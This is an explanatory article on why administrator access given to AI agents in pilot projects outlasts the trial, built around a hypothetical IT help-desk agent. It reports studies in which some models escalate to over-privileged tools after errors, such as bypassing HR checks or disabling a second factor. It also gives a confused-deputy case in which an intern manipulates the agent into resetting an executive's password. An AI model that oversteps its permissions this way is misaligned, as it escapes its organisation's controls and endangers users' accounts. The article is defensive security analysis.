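# Temporary administrator access for AI agents in pilot projects, and why it persists

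## What an AI agent's access consists of

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools and accounts. Before adopting one, an organisation usually runs a pilot, a trial of limited length and scope that should end in a decision to adopt the agent, change it or stop. The agent needs access to the organisation's systems to be useful in the trial. The people who set it up sometimes give it administrator privileges, which let it change a system itself, including its accounts, its settings and what other users may do. They intend these privileges to last as long as the trial, but the agent can still have them long afterwards.

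An AI agent's access is a set of separate records and secrets, which different people create in different places. Removing one may leave others working.

A company tries out an IT help-desk agent for six weeks. The agent handles simple requests that employees email to the help desk, mostly about forgotten passwords. The administrator who sets it up is in a hurry, so she uses a service account (an account for software rather than a person) that a nightly script already uses to set up new employees. She gives that account the broadest administrator role in the company's directory, the central system that stores who has an account and what each account may do. Then she creates an API key, a long secret string, and pastes it into the agent's configuration. Finally, the IT manager clicks "allow" on a consent screen, which lets the agent's software work in the help-desk mailbox and the company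 files through his account. This consent is called an OAuth grant, after the standard it uses. The software receives tokens that give it access through his account, but it doesn't receive his password.

### From identity to session

On the third day, Maria in sales writes from her phone that she can't log in to her computer. The agent reads her message using access the IT manager consented to, the language model chooses a password reset, and the agent's software sends the request to the directory. Five layers of access determine whether the reset succeeds.

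The bottom layer is the identity, the name a system uses for whoever is acting. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which papers on AI agents still cite, calls this a "principal" and defines it as "the unit of accountability in a computer system". For Maria's reset, the identity is the service account. The directory checks that this account exists and is enabled, but it has no entry for the agent itself.

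Next the directory looks for a grant, the recorded decision that gives an identity a set of permissions. It finds the entry the administrator added on the first day, which assigns the service account the administrator role. A minimal grant contains little besides the identity and its role. The administrator knows that this one was made for a six-week trial, and there may be a ticket that mentions the trial, but the grant has no record of it.

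The role is a named bundle of permissions, and the directory now checks whether it allows the agent to reset this particular person's password. In Entra ID, Microsoft's directory service, a Password Administrator can reset passwords for people with no administrator role, for other Password Administrators and for holders of a few minor roles. If the person has any other role, Microsoft blocks the reset. An agent with that role could reset Maria's password but not those of most of the IT department, whereas the role in the example can reset anyone's.

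Before any of this happens, the agent must present a credential, which is meant to prove its identity. People set up the layers in the order given here, but a request has to pass the credential check first. Here the credential is the API key. *Back to the Future*, by two identity specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that a static key does not prove identity, since any person or program with a copy can use it.

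Once the directory accepts the key, it opens a session, during which the software attaches a token to each request instead of presenting the key again. How often the directory rechecks the lower layers during a session is a design choice. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted a check on every access, a rule they named complete mediation, and they distrusted designs that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from May 2026 that the Australian Signals Directorate co-wrote with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, warns that if a system evaluates an agent's permissions only at start-up, an attacker can exploit a stale "allow". The layers can therefore end at different times. If the administrator removes the role at noon, the agent might go on resetting passwords for a while in a session that began at eleven.

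The IT manager's consent gives the agent a second, smaller set of access, separate from the service account's. It uses his own account as the identity, a list of permitted uses instead of a role, and tokens as the credential. Deleting the service account would not affect it.

### What administrator privileges add

Ordinary permissions let an identity use a system, for instance to read a file or close a ticket, while administrator privileges let it change the system. Microsoft counts a permission as privileged if it lets its holder delegate management of the directory to others, modify credentials or the policies for sign-in and access, or reach restricted data. Even a routine password reset is therefore privileged, because it modifies a credential. Whoever sets Maria's new password can sign in as Maria, unless a second factor such as a code on her phone stops them. So a help-desk agent that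 resets passwords needs more than ordinary permissions, and the question is how much more. Microsoft's list of built-in roles for Entra ID shows the range.

| Role | What the holder can do | What the help-desk agent could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Helpdesk Administrator | Reset passwords for non-administrators and other Helpdesk Administrators | Maria's reset |
| User Administrator | Manage all aspects of users and groups, and reset passwords for some administrators | Create a new account and put it in any ordinary group |
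| Application Administrator | Create and manage all aspects of application registrations | Register another application and issue it a key |
| Privileged Role Administrator | Manage who holds which role | Give a role to any account, its own included |
| Global Administrator | Manage all aspects of the directory and of the Microsoft services that rely on it | All of the above |

The role in the example corresponds to the last row. From the second row down, the holder can create accounts, create keys or change other people's access, so a list of the agent's current permissions is a poor guide to what it can reach. Saltzer and Schroeder ask, "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?" Answering that requires checking whether O'Hara has access now, whether he can change who has access, whether he can change who may make that change, and so on up. A Global Administrator can make nearly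 all of these changes.

The agent can also use these powers to create accounts and keys that are separate from its own account. Suppose that in week two someone asks the agent for a shared scanner account. The agent creates the account, gives it a role that lets it work, and issues a key. No attack is involved, but if the company deletes the agent's service account at the end of the trial, the scanner account and its key remain.

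Power over other people's access is also easy to overlook in a review. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) describes this power as gatekeeping. An agent may have no access to sensitive data but still have the authority to approve someone else's access. A check on who can open the payroll files would miss that agent.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend prohibiting agents from modifying their own privileges. Microsoft does not allow anyone to assign the Global, Privileged Role or User Administrator roles to an agent identity, which is a directory entry made specifically for an AI agent. It does permit the AI Administrator role, although it marks that role as privileged. The help-desk example is still possible on Microsoft's platform because the restriction applies only to agent identities, and the administrator used an ordinary service account instead.

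### Whose name goes in the log

An agent can run under its own identity, a service account it shares with other software, or an employee's identity. The choice makes a large difference to anyone who later reads the log to find out who did what, even when it doesn't change what the agent can do on a given day.

When an agent has its own identity, its actions appear under its own name and can be traced to it, at least in principle. Microsoft gives agents a special kind of the directory entry that applications already use. This entry has no credential of its own; according to Microsoft, a template called a blueprint obtains tokens for it. Microsoft's audit log records agents' actions under the existing headings for applications, service principals (roughly, the accounts of applications) and users, and marks the agents in a field called agentType. A reader who doesn't know about the field would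 take an agent for another application. A separate log of requests to Microsoft's Graph programming interface doesn't distinguish agents from other identities, so Microsoft tells administrators to combine it with the sign-in logs to identify the agents.

A shared service account takes most of that away. Saltzer and Schroeder used the term "protection group" for a principal that several individuals use. They defined a principal as the unit of accountability, so an action under a shared account can be traced to the group but not to a particular member. In the example, the directory records that the service account reset Maria's password. It records the nightly script's work under the same name, and would do the same for an intruder who had copied the key. An investigator might be able to infer which of them acted from the hour or the network address, if the log keeps those.

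In the third arrangement, the agent acts under the employee's own identity. The worse way to do this is for the employee to give the agent a password or run it on a computer where they are already signed in. The agent then has all of the employee's access, and the log attributes its actions to the employee. NIST objects that this undermines non-repudiation, the property that a person can't credibly deny an action that the record attributes to them. The employee can blame the agent for something they did themselves, and can also be blamed for something the agent did. The better way is delegation, in which the employee consents and the agent receives its own tokens. OAuth works this way, as does Microsoft's "on-behalf-of" mode for agents, which it offers alongside a mode in which agents act as themselves. A delegated token can identify both the application and the person, so the log can show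 both if the service records them.

The help-desk pilot uses two of these arrangements at once, and neither logs actions under the agent's own name. Password resets are logged under the service account. The emails and files the agent opens are logged under the IT manager's name, at best with the application's name next to it.

Even a perfect log entry in the agent's own name wouldn't show who asked for the action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) observes that the user who requests a task, the actor that chooses the action, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be different parties. In Maria's reset, she asks, the model chooses, the agent's software holds the key, and the directory receives the request. Suppose an intern tells the agent that the finance director is travelling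 and needs a new password sent to an address the intern provides. If the agent complies, the directory receives a valid request from an account authorized to make it. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone with few privileges gets a highly privileged program to do what they couldn't do themselves. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that the resulting logs look legitimate and so delay detection. They still want every agent to be a distinct principal with its own keys or certificates, which seems right, since otherwise an investigator couldn't trace the action even to the agent.

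### Least privilege, for a holder that picks its own steps

The standard rule for how much access the help-desk agent should have is the principle of least privilege, under which an identity holds only the permissions its task requires. The usual source is Saltzer and Schroeder, who wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. They added that it leaves fewer privileged programs to interact in unwanted ways, and fewer to audit when somebody suspects misuse. Least privilege was one of their eight design principles. According to *Security Design Principles* (2012), these grew out of a list of five that Saltzer had published the year before their paper, based on his experience with Multics, an early time-sharing system. Saltzer and Schroeder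 thought the principles "serve best as warnings" rather than as absolute rules, so a violation is a reason to look harder at the design.

Under the principle, the agent in the example should have something like the Helpdesk Administrator role, and giving it the broad role is a clear violation. But the principle dates from a time when people or fixed programs held permissions, and an agent differs from both.

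The nightly script creates accounts in the same order every night, and anyone who reads its code can list the permissions it needs. Any extra permissions go unused unless somebody changes the script or steals its key. The agent, by contrast, might get the request "Maria has to be in the payroll system by noon". It could reset her password. With the broad role, it could also switch off the second factor for her account, add her to a group with wider access, or create a new account for her. Each of these would satisfy the request as worded. NIST describes agents as trying several paths to a goal in ways that are hard to predict, and sometimes using tools or data that nobody expected. A test run doesn't reliably show what an agent will do later because, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note, it may act differently on two identical prompts.

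Because an agent chooses its own steps, it is harder to say in advance which permissions it needs, which is a reason to grant some extra. But extra permissions are also more dangerous with an agent, because it may use one that a script would never touch if doing so helps finish the task. For a help desk agent, this danger should easily outweigh the case for extra permissions, since everyone knows what a password reset requires. For an agent with a vaguer job, such as "fix whatever is broken", it is hard to know in advance which permissions the work will require.

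Parisel goes further and argues that least privilege is not enough for agents, even when applied well, because agents can combine their permissions with each other and with those of other agents. If the help-desk agent can write to a folder from which a finance agent takes its instructions, each permission looks harmless by itself, but together they give the help-desk agent some influence over payments. To complement ordinary access control, he proposes a test called "least autonomy", which counts what an agent could bring about through the other agents it can influence. His paper is a preprint with a mathematical model and a worked example, so it can show which combinations a set of permissions allows, but not how often agents use them. In the help-desk pilot, ordinary access control would already have caught the largest problem, which is that an agent for resetting passwords can create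 administrators.

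## What makes a permission temporary

The help-desk agent's grant doesn't record the six-week trial, so it would look the same if the administrator had meant the role to last ten years. People call this access temporary, but they also use the word for access that a system cuts off on a fixed date. A grant is temporary in intention when people expect to remove it, and temporary in effect when it ends at a date or event without anyone having to act.

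A grant can expire even though nobody meant it to be temporary. For example, a company's default settings may end every role after a year, including the roles of people who still need them. Those people complain and get their access back. When a grant is meant to be temporary but nothing ends it, the agent keeps access it no longer needs, and nobody has a reason to complain.

According to STIG Viewer's online copy of NIST's catalogue of security controls, *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, organisations should automatically remove or disable temporary and emergency accounts after a set period, "rather than at the convenience of the system administrator". This rule applies to accounts, but the help-desk agent's service account is permanent and only its role is supposed to be temporary, so a company could follow the rule and still leave the role in place. Microsoft divides role assignments in Entra ID into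 time-bound ones, which have start and end dates, and permanent ones. The administrator made a permanent assignment for a six-week trial.

### Purpose, grant, credential and session

An agent's access can be said to end when its purpose, grant, credential or session ends, and these can each end on a different day.

The purpose ends when the job is finished or turns into a different job. For the help-desk agent, that is day 42 at the latest. It ends earlier if the IT department starts using the agent to set up laptops in week four, because nobody considered that work when they approved its access. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) proposes a "transition envelope", which specifies in advance the changes to an agent or its task that a grant may survive. Any other change suspends the grant, even if the agent's next request is a small one. Ordinary OAuth permissions have no equivalent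 and, as Surapani and colleagues point out, they don't encode a task's purpose or expire when the task is complete.

On a small scale, a grant can be made to end with its purpose. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a monitor for coding agents. In the paper's main example, an agent has to carry a timeout setting from one file into another. PORTICO grants access to the second file on request and withdraws it as soon as the tests pass. In controlled tasks, PORTICO refused all ten attempts to reuse withdrawn access, while a comparison system that granted the same access but never withdrew it allowed all ten. The design more or less guaranteed that difference. The more useful result is that both systems completed the tasks equally well, so withdrawing access did not harm the work. But someone has to specify in advance which event ends each grant, and a help-desk trial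 has no obvious equivalent of a passing test.

The grant ends when someone removes it or it reaches an end date. The credential has its own lifetime, and it's easy to set an end date on one and believe it applies to the other. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, has a setting called VALID UNTIL for its roles, which are its accounts. According to the manual, the date applies only to the role's password, not to other login methods. If an administrator set the date to day 42, an agent that logs in with a certificate could still have access on day 43.

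Whether temporary access can be ended early varies even within one company's products. In AWS, Amazon's cloud service, temporary credentials can last from 15 minutes to 36 hours. *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*, an AWS guide, says that AWS checks the permissions behind these credentials at every request, so removing the permissions stops the credentials from working within minutes. But in a question on AWS's own forum, *temp credentials still valid despite deleted the s3 access grant*, a customer of its storage service describes credentials that still worked after their grant was deleted, and one reply says they work until they expire. AWS's *Revoke user access* also warns that a disabled user with an open session in its access portal can continue to take on new roles until an administrator removes their access. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company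 data after their work is done*, which reports on a survey by Delinea, a seller of access controls, says some organisations can revoke an agent's credentials immediately but need longer to end its session.

### What remains on day 43

Suppose that on day 42 the IT manager announces that the trial is over and that employees should take password problems to the staff again. Nobody opens the directory or stops the agent's software. The next morning, the agent still has all of this:

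| What remains | Where it came from | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| The administrator role on the service account | The administrator assigned it on day 1 | Someone removes it |
| The API key | The administrator created it on day 1 | Someone revokes it, unless the directory's keys expire |
| The current session | The agent's software opened it with the key | It runs out, but the software can open another |
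| Access to the mailbox and the company files | The IT manager clicked "allow" | Someone withdraws his consent |
| The scanner account, with its own role and key | The agent created them in week two | Someone finds the account and removes it |

Only the session is sure to end without anyone acting, but its ending doesn't remove access while the key still works. How long the key works depends on the product. AWS's *Secure access keys* states that long-term keys remain valid until someone revokes them. Retiring the application that used a key doesn't revoke it, as eSecurity Planet's *Thousands of Leaked AWS Access Keys Are Still Active* reports, citing research by Truffle Security, a company that sells tools for finding leaked keys. Among the 2,903 leaked, still-working AWS keys whose creation dates the researchers could retrieve, the median age was about five years and the oldest key was 17.4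 years old. Because the sample contains only leaked keys that still worked, it can't be used to estimate what share of all keys last that long.

The administrator can't clear the list by deleting the service account, because the nightly script needs that account to set up new employees. She has to remove the role, the key, the consent and the scanner account one by one, and she may have no note of the scanner account. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that revoking access doesn't recall information that a recipient already has. If the agent emailed someone a company file in week three, that person will still have it after she removes all four.

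### How this differs from other access problems

The inventory shows temporary access that still works even though its purpose is over and people meant to remove it. The help-desk agent also has other access problems, some dating from day 1.

One problem is that the role was far too broad for the job, which would have been a mistake even if the access had ended on time.

Another is standing access, which is in force whether or not a task needs it. Microsoft contrasts an administrator who is always active with one who has to activate the role and then holds it for a set period. The agent's role was in force at three in the morning, when nobody had asked for anything. An end date on day 42 would have made the role temporary in effect, but it would still have been standing access for six weeks. Some auditors check only whether there is an end date. STIG Viewer (2025) reproduces a security configuration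 rule for Entra ID that a system fails if any active privileged role has the end time "Permanent". An auditor who applied this rule could have flagged the help-desk grant on day 1 without asking what anyone intended.

Privilege creep is the gradual accumulation of permissions. The agent might get access to the laptop inventory in week two and to the payroll system in week four, each time for a good reason, until it can do far more than anyone would have approved at once. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep memory and permissions between tasks, describes a related problem, privilege drift, in which a permission granted for one purpose silently comes to cover another. The survey separately discusses agents that still hold a permission long after the consent behind it has lapsed, which is closer to the situation on day 43. In practice, temporary grants that nobody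 removes add to privilege creep. An agent can even start with years of accumulated permissions if it inherits the access of a long-serving employee, as Help Net Security notes.

Finally, an account can lack an owner, a named person who is answerable for it. On day 43 the help-desk agent still has one, because the administrator works at the company and could remove all of its access that day if she thought of it. If she leaves in month five without handing over, the access will also have no owner, and the next person may not know what it was for. *When Digital Workers Keep Their Old Badges*, a blog post, opens with a recruiting pilot whose owner moved to another team. A developer then reused the agent's old connection for a different project. The post gives no source for the story, so it's best read as an illustration.

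Breadth and duration are the two that people most often run together, perhaps because the same grant so often has both problems. They vary independently:

| | Ends without anyone acting | Lasts until someone removes it |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | A Helpdesk Administrator role that expires on day 42 | A Helpdesk Administrator role with no end date |
| **Broad** | A Global Administrator role that lasts four hours, for installing the agent | The administrator role in the help-desk trial |

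The table leaves out intention, which matters for the narrow role with no end date. That role may be what the agent should have if the company adopts it after the trial, but if the company rejects the agent and forgets the role, access that was meant to be temporary remains. The four-hour Global Administrator role is also riskier than its place in the table suggests, because four hours is plenty of time to create another account.

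### Hard cases

**One-hour tokens from a permanent role.** Many agents use tokens that expire quickly, but their access lasts as long as they can request new ones. According to AWS, the credentials that come with one of its roles last one hour by default, and an administrator can raise this to twelve. The agent's software can request a new set every hour for as long as the role exists. Revoking the sessions doesn't change this. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* explains that the command blocks everyone who took on the role before that moment or within about 30 seconds after it, but not anyone who takes it on later. Short-lived tokens are still useful because a thief who copies one can use it for an hour instead of for years.

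Okta, which sells identity services, issues API tokens that last 30 days, but every use restarts the 30 days. Okta says this effectively prevents active tokens from expiring. A help-desk agent that contacts the directory every few minutes would therefore keep its token for as long as it ran. If someone stopped the agent on day 42, the token would expire around day 72. The 30-day limit takes effect only after the agent stops using the token, regardless of when the trial ends.

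Okta also ends a token when someone deactivates the account that created it. But to avoid interruptions, Okta advises customers to create tokens from a service account that they won't deactivate and whose "super admin permissions" won't change. That advice is reasonable for a nightly script that has to keep running, but a company running a trial needs the token to stop working when the trial ends.

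Access can be renewed and still be temporary if someone other than the agent has to approve the renewal. In Microsoft Entra ID, a user can ask to extend a time-bound role or renew an expired one, but an administrator must approve either request. Santos-Grueiro's PORTICO has a similar rule. The model can't reopen a closed grant by asking again, because reopening requires a new event from a trusted source, such as a person's approval. In both designs, access ends unless someone decides to continue it. An administrator who approves every request without reading it could still keep the access going for years.

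**Some pilots have no end date.** People who call a project a pilot presumably expect to make a decision at some point, but without a date, nobody can tell when the access is overdue. The access is then temporary in effect only if the grant has its own end date. For example, a role that expires every 30 days unless someone renews it is temporary even if the pilot lasts a year. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends explicit renewal conditions for scheduled agents that can repeatedly change live systems, because the policies and assumptions behind their access may have changed since someone approved it.

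Access is not temporary in effect if someone switches off the agent but leaves its role in place. The agent can no longer use the role, but anyone with a copy of the key can open a new session, and whoever switches the agent back on gets all of its old access. A company might keep the role to preserve a record of the agent. Surapani and colleagues propose four states for an agent's identity (registered, active, suspended and retired), so that an organisation doesn't confuse revoking access with deleting the record that auditors will need.

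When an administrator role expires, a key that its holder created may or may not keep its powers, depending on which account the key belongs to. If it belongs to the holder's own account, it normally loses its administrator powers when the role expires. Okta's tokens work this way, because their permissions change with those of the user who created them. If the key belongs to a different account with its own role, such as the scanner account, it continues to work. This is derived access, meaning access that someone created using an earlier grant and that no longer depends on that grant. If a grant lets its holder create accounts, keys or roles, an end date on the grant alone doesn't make all of the resulting access temporary.

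Derived access can be intentional. In November 2025, AWS introduced temporary delegation, which lets a supplier set up its product in a customer's account without requiring the customer to create a persistent role for the setup (AWS 2025). The supplier requests certain permissions, the customer approves them, and they expire after at most twelve hours. Before then, the supplier can create a role for its continuing work, and AWS's *IAM temporary delegation* states that this role persists after the delegated access ends. In an example from AWS's *Understanding permissions*, a data-processing supplier uses the temporary permissions to create servers, storage and a role. Afterwards, the role lets the supplier start and stop the servers, read the customer's data and store the results.

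AWS requires every such role to have a permission boundary, an upper limit on what the role can do, and the customer can review the boundary before approving the request. The boundary doesn't give the role an end date. If a supplier installed a pilot agent this way, the setup permissions would expire within twelve hours, but the role would still be there on day 43 unless someone had removed it.

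## Why pilots start with administrator access

The administrator in the help-desk example chose the broadest role for four reasons. She didn't know what employees would ask for, and she thought every refused action would take time from a six-week trial. The nightly script's account already existed. She also expected any damage from a small trial to be small. These reasons make up most of the case for broad access in a pilot. Each is partly true, but none justifies an administrator role for this agent. The case is much stronger for an agent that works in an isolated copy of the company's systems, which hers doesn't.

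### Predicting what the agent will need

An agent chooses its own steps, so nobody can list the permissions it will use by reading its code. The permissions needed to deploy one are also hard to predict. AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* explains that they depend on what the project contains, so no single minimal policy fits every project.

Uncertainty can't be the whole explanation, because fixed programs often have too much access as well. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites research by Koishybayev and colleagues on 447,000 GitHub workflows, which are scripts that run automatically, for instance when code changes. Of these, 99.8% had more privileges than necessary, even though anyone can read such a script and work out roughly what it needs.

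Software can also do some of the predicting. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested a system that reads each task and works out which permissions it requires before the agent starts. The data are 600 requests from six departments of a fictional company. Each request's label lists the smallest set of permissions that would complete it, drawn from fifteen permissions such as reading the database or sending email outside the company. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of the requests and had it predict the permissions for the other 100.

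The system grants a permission only if the department's role allows it, the model predicts that the task needs it, and no rule forbids combining it with another permission. Noyan weights each permission from 1 to 3 by how dangerous it is. An agent with all fifteen scores 31, which is roughly equivalent to the help-desk agent's role. Limiting agents to their department's role reduced this score by 27.9%. Adding the model's predictions raised the reduction to 84.4%, leaving the average task with permissions worth about 4.9 points, of which only about half a point was unnecessary. The rules against combinations made no difference, because the model never granted a combination they forbid.

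The 84.4% figure somewhat overstates the system's performance, because it also counts permissions that the tasks needed. The system withheld at least one needed permission in 23 of the 100 test tasks. Noyan also tried Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model, as the predictor, with six examples and no further training. It withheld a needed permission in only 11% of tasks, but it granted an unneeded one in 42%, nearly twice as often as the trained model. Before the experiment, Noyan had set two conditions for real use. Fewer than 10% of tasks could lose a needed permission, and the average precision (the share of granted permissions that tasks needed) had to be at least 0.90. No configuration met both conditions.

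All of the requests were also harmless. An attacker who can influence the task description, for example by writing to the help desk, might get the model to grant too much access. Noyan leaves that test for later. Another benchmark, *AuthBench*, points to the same two kinds of error. According to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), its results show that leading models can withhold access a task needs while granting access it doesn't.

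The premise is true in that nobody can yet predict an agent's needs exactly, but in Noyan's data even a flawed prediction came much closer to what the tasks required than full permissions did. The help-desk agent's needs are also easier to predict than those of Noyan's six departments, because most of its requests are for the same thing.

A company can also set permissions without predicting what the agent will be asked to do. In a post on its security blog, AWS advises customers to assume that an agent could use any permission it has, and to ask how much damage it could do if it acted outside its intended purpose. Although nobody can list every request the help-desk agent will get in six weeks, everyone at the company would agree on the first day that it must never appoint an administrator, which is enough to rule out its current role.

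### Whether an agent leaves spare permissions alone

Extra permissions would matter less if the agent never used them. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents use them, with eleven models in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario has one task and six tools, any of which can complete the task alone. Three tools are ordinary, and three have more power than the task requires. In one scenario, the agent has to record an employee's new manager. It can use the HR system, which checks the change and notifies people, or it can write directly to the employee database and skip the checks. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, such as a service being down for maintenance, but a second call works.

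Yang and colleagues counted how often a model used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones. Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was highest for Qwen3-8B, a small model, at 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Models used powerful tools much more often after errors. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one in 13 scenarios after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two.

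Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same scenarios on eight models. They found that this count misses many cases in which a model tries each ordinary tool once and then turns to a powerful one, even though a second try would have worked. Kimi K2.5 escalated in 18.0% of scenarios by the original count, but it used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3%.

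When the three smallest models were run without any errors, the two Qwen models used a powerful tool in only 8.1% and 6.1% of scenarios, compared with 70.4% and 87.7% when the ordinary tools failed at first. Errors made no difference to the third model, Llama-3.1-8B. New connections probably fail more often than established ones, so an agent with a broad role may be most likely to use a powerful tool during the pilot.

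In this experiment, Parkinson and colleagues mainly tested whether it helps to show the agent how powerful each tool is. They added a short note to every tool's description, giving its class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. On Qwen3.5-397B, the notes halved the escalation rate by the original count, from 38.4% to 19.1%. But the share of scenarios in which the model used a powerful tool at any point fell only from 77.2% to 73.0%, mostly because it tried the remaining ordinary tools first and then escalated anyway. A similar note about each tool's response time didn't reduce escalation on any model, so the effect came from the information about privilege.

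The notes usually worked better when combined with an instruction to use the least powerful tool and to retry after an error. With both, Qwen3.5-397B finished 51.1% of scenarios without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%, the largest gain of any model tested. It still failed to do this in about half the scenarios. Notes and instructions therefore can't replace a limit that the agent is unable to cross, as the paper also concludes.

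Every scenario in these experiments has three tempting tools, and none of the tools is real, so the rates are not a forecast for a help-desk agent. The rates also vary enormously between models, but newer models have not clearly solved the problem. *FORTIS* (2026) tests ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and gives them ordinary documentation without privilege labels. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* summarises the *FORTIS* result as substantial over-privilege.

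The experiments also show a problem with a common plan, which is to give the agent broad access, record which permissions it uses and remove the rest. If the help-desk agent deals with an error by switching off someone's second factor, the record will list that permission as used, so the agent will keep it.

### What a refusal costs

Suppose the help-desk agent starts with the narrow Helpdesk Administrator role and lacks a permission five times, and someone takes two days each time to decide whether to add it. The agent can keep resetting passwords while one request waits. It would lose ten of the trial's thirty working days only if it had to stop completely each time. The delay mainly affects the employee who sent the request, and a staff member can handle that request by hand.

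More frequent refusals would be a burden. At the error rates in Noyan's test, an agent with 20 requests a day would wrongly lack a permission for two to five of them. But refusals also produce a list of what the agent asked for and didn't have, which a company wouldn't get from a pilot with the broadest role. If the company adopts the agent, that list is a good place to start when someone has to decide which permissions it keeps.

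Telling an agent to use less power doesn't necessarily make it complete fewer tasks either. In the experiment with the privilege notes, the instruction on its own raised the share of completed scenarios on four of the eight models and lowered it by less than four percentage points on three others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. It completed 19.9% of scenarios without the instruction and 32.0% with it, probably because the instruction also told it to retry.

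A company could instead have the agent ask a person whenever it needs more access, but people may agree to almost anything to get on with their work. Parkinson and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. By itself, this is weak evidence that people approve too readily, since most of those requests may have been reasonable, but it does suggest that prompts seldom stop an agent's actions.

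Their proposal, elastic least privilege, would replace most of the prompts with a price. Their example is a coding agent with a common type of GitHub token, which gives it about 40 tools in every repository its user can access. Sixteen of those tools can change things. The agent needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository, but its next task may be to fix a failing build, which requires it to write code.

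Under the proposal, the agent has a small baseline of permissions, and its owner sets an outer limit. The agent can get more permissions up to that limit without waiting for anyone, but each minute it holds them uses up part of a budget that slowly refills. It loses the extra permissions when their time runs out, when it returns them or when the budget is empty.

The price per minute is the power of the extra permissions multiplied by a risk factor. In the paper's example, reading could have a power of 1, writing 3 and administering 9. The risk factor is 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the session already contains. One forbidden combination is content from untrusted people, sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change something. An agent that reads public issue reports already has one of the three parts, so φ is 1/3 and the factor is 1.5. Reading the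 code of a public repository then costs 1.5 units a minute. Writing to it adds a second part, which raises φ to 2/3 and the factor to 3, so reading and writing together cost (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. The system refuses any permission that would complete the combination, whatever the agent could pay.

Charging for permissions gives the agent a reason to request few of them and return them early. If it reads for six minutes, then reads and writes for six more and returns both permissions, it is charged 93 units, including a small surcharge for repeated requests. If it requested both permissions at the start and kept them for 20 minutes, it would be charged 240 units.

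Parkinson and colleagues chose these numbers to illustrate the idea and report no test of the full system. The experiment with the privilege notes gives some reason for doubt, since models that saw the costs often delayed escalating rather than avoiding it, although the experiment did not charge them for escalating. The proposal also works only if every route to the company's systems passes through the component that issues the permissions. If an administrator pastes a separate key into the agent's configuration, the agent can bypass that component.

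The outer limit is useful even without the prices. Before the trial, the company could decide that the agent may get permission to manage ordinary groups within an hour of requesting it, but may never get a role that lets it appoint administrators. Someone would have to be available to answer those requests, which seems a modest burden for a six-week trial.

### Borrowed accounts and ready-made roles

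The administrator used the nightly script's account because it already existed, and many organisations seem to do something similar. In January 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, surveyed IT and security professionals about AI agents. Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, reports which identities agents act under:

| Identity | Share of respondents |
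|---|---|
| An application or workload identity | 52% |
| A shared or generic service account | 43% |
| A dedicated identity for the agent | 36% |
| A person's identity | 31% |
| Unsure | 12% |

The answers overlap, so the figures for shared and personal accounts can't be added to get the share of organisations that borrow accounts. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *More than two thirds of organizations cannot clearly distinguish AI agent*, 228 people responded, and Aembit, which sells access management for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The survey covers agents in general, so it can't show whether agents in pilots borrow accounts more often than established agents do.

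A borrowed account comes with permissions that somebody chose for a different purpose, though they aren't always broad. In the same survey, 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than they need, most of them only "somewhat". Cloud Security Alliance's *Who's Behind That Action?* (2026) reports that only 18% of respondents base an agent's access on the agent's own permissions. More often, they base it on existing automation rules, the permissions of the person making the request or a shared account.

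Baron reports how long it takes to set up and maintain a typical agent's login. About a third of respondents didn't know. Of those who gave an estimate, a quarter said less than a day and 40% said four days or more, which is a lot in a six-week trial. But the question doesn't separate new accounts from existing ones, so the answers don't show how much time borrowing an account saves. An agent that borrows an account still needs a credential and some configuration. The help-desk administrator had to create a key and paste it in either way, so borrowing only saved her from adding a directory entry and deciding its role.

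It is often even quicker for developers to run the agent with their own credentials. AWS describes developers who let coding assistants use their administrator credentials, a shared development role or even a production role, but gives no figures for how many do this. It objects that those permissions are broad because a person uses judgement about what to delete and when, which the agent lacks.

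In AWS's example, the developer chooses the agent's role with one line in a configuration file. Naming a narrow role takes no longer than naming an administrator role if the narrow one already exists. AWS recommends creating narrow roles specifically for agents. If an organisation does this before its first pilot, borrowing an administrator role saves little time. The organisation only has to do this work once for each kind of agent.

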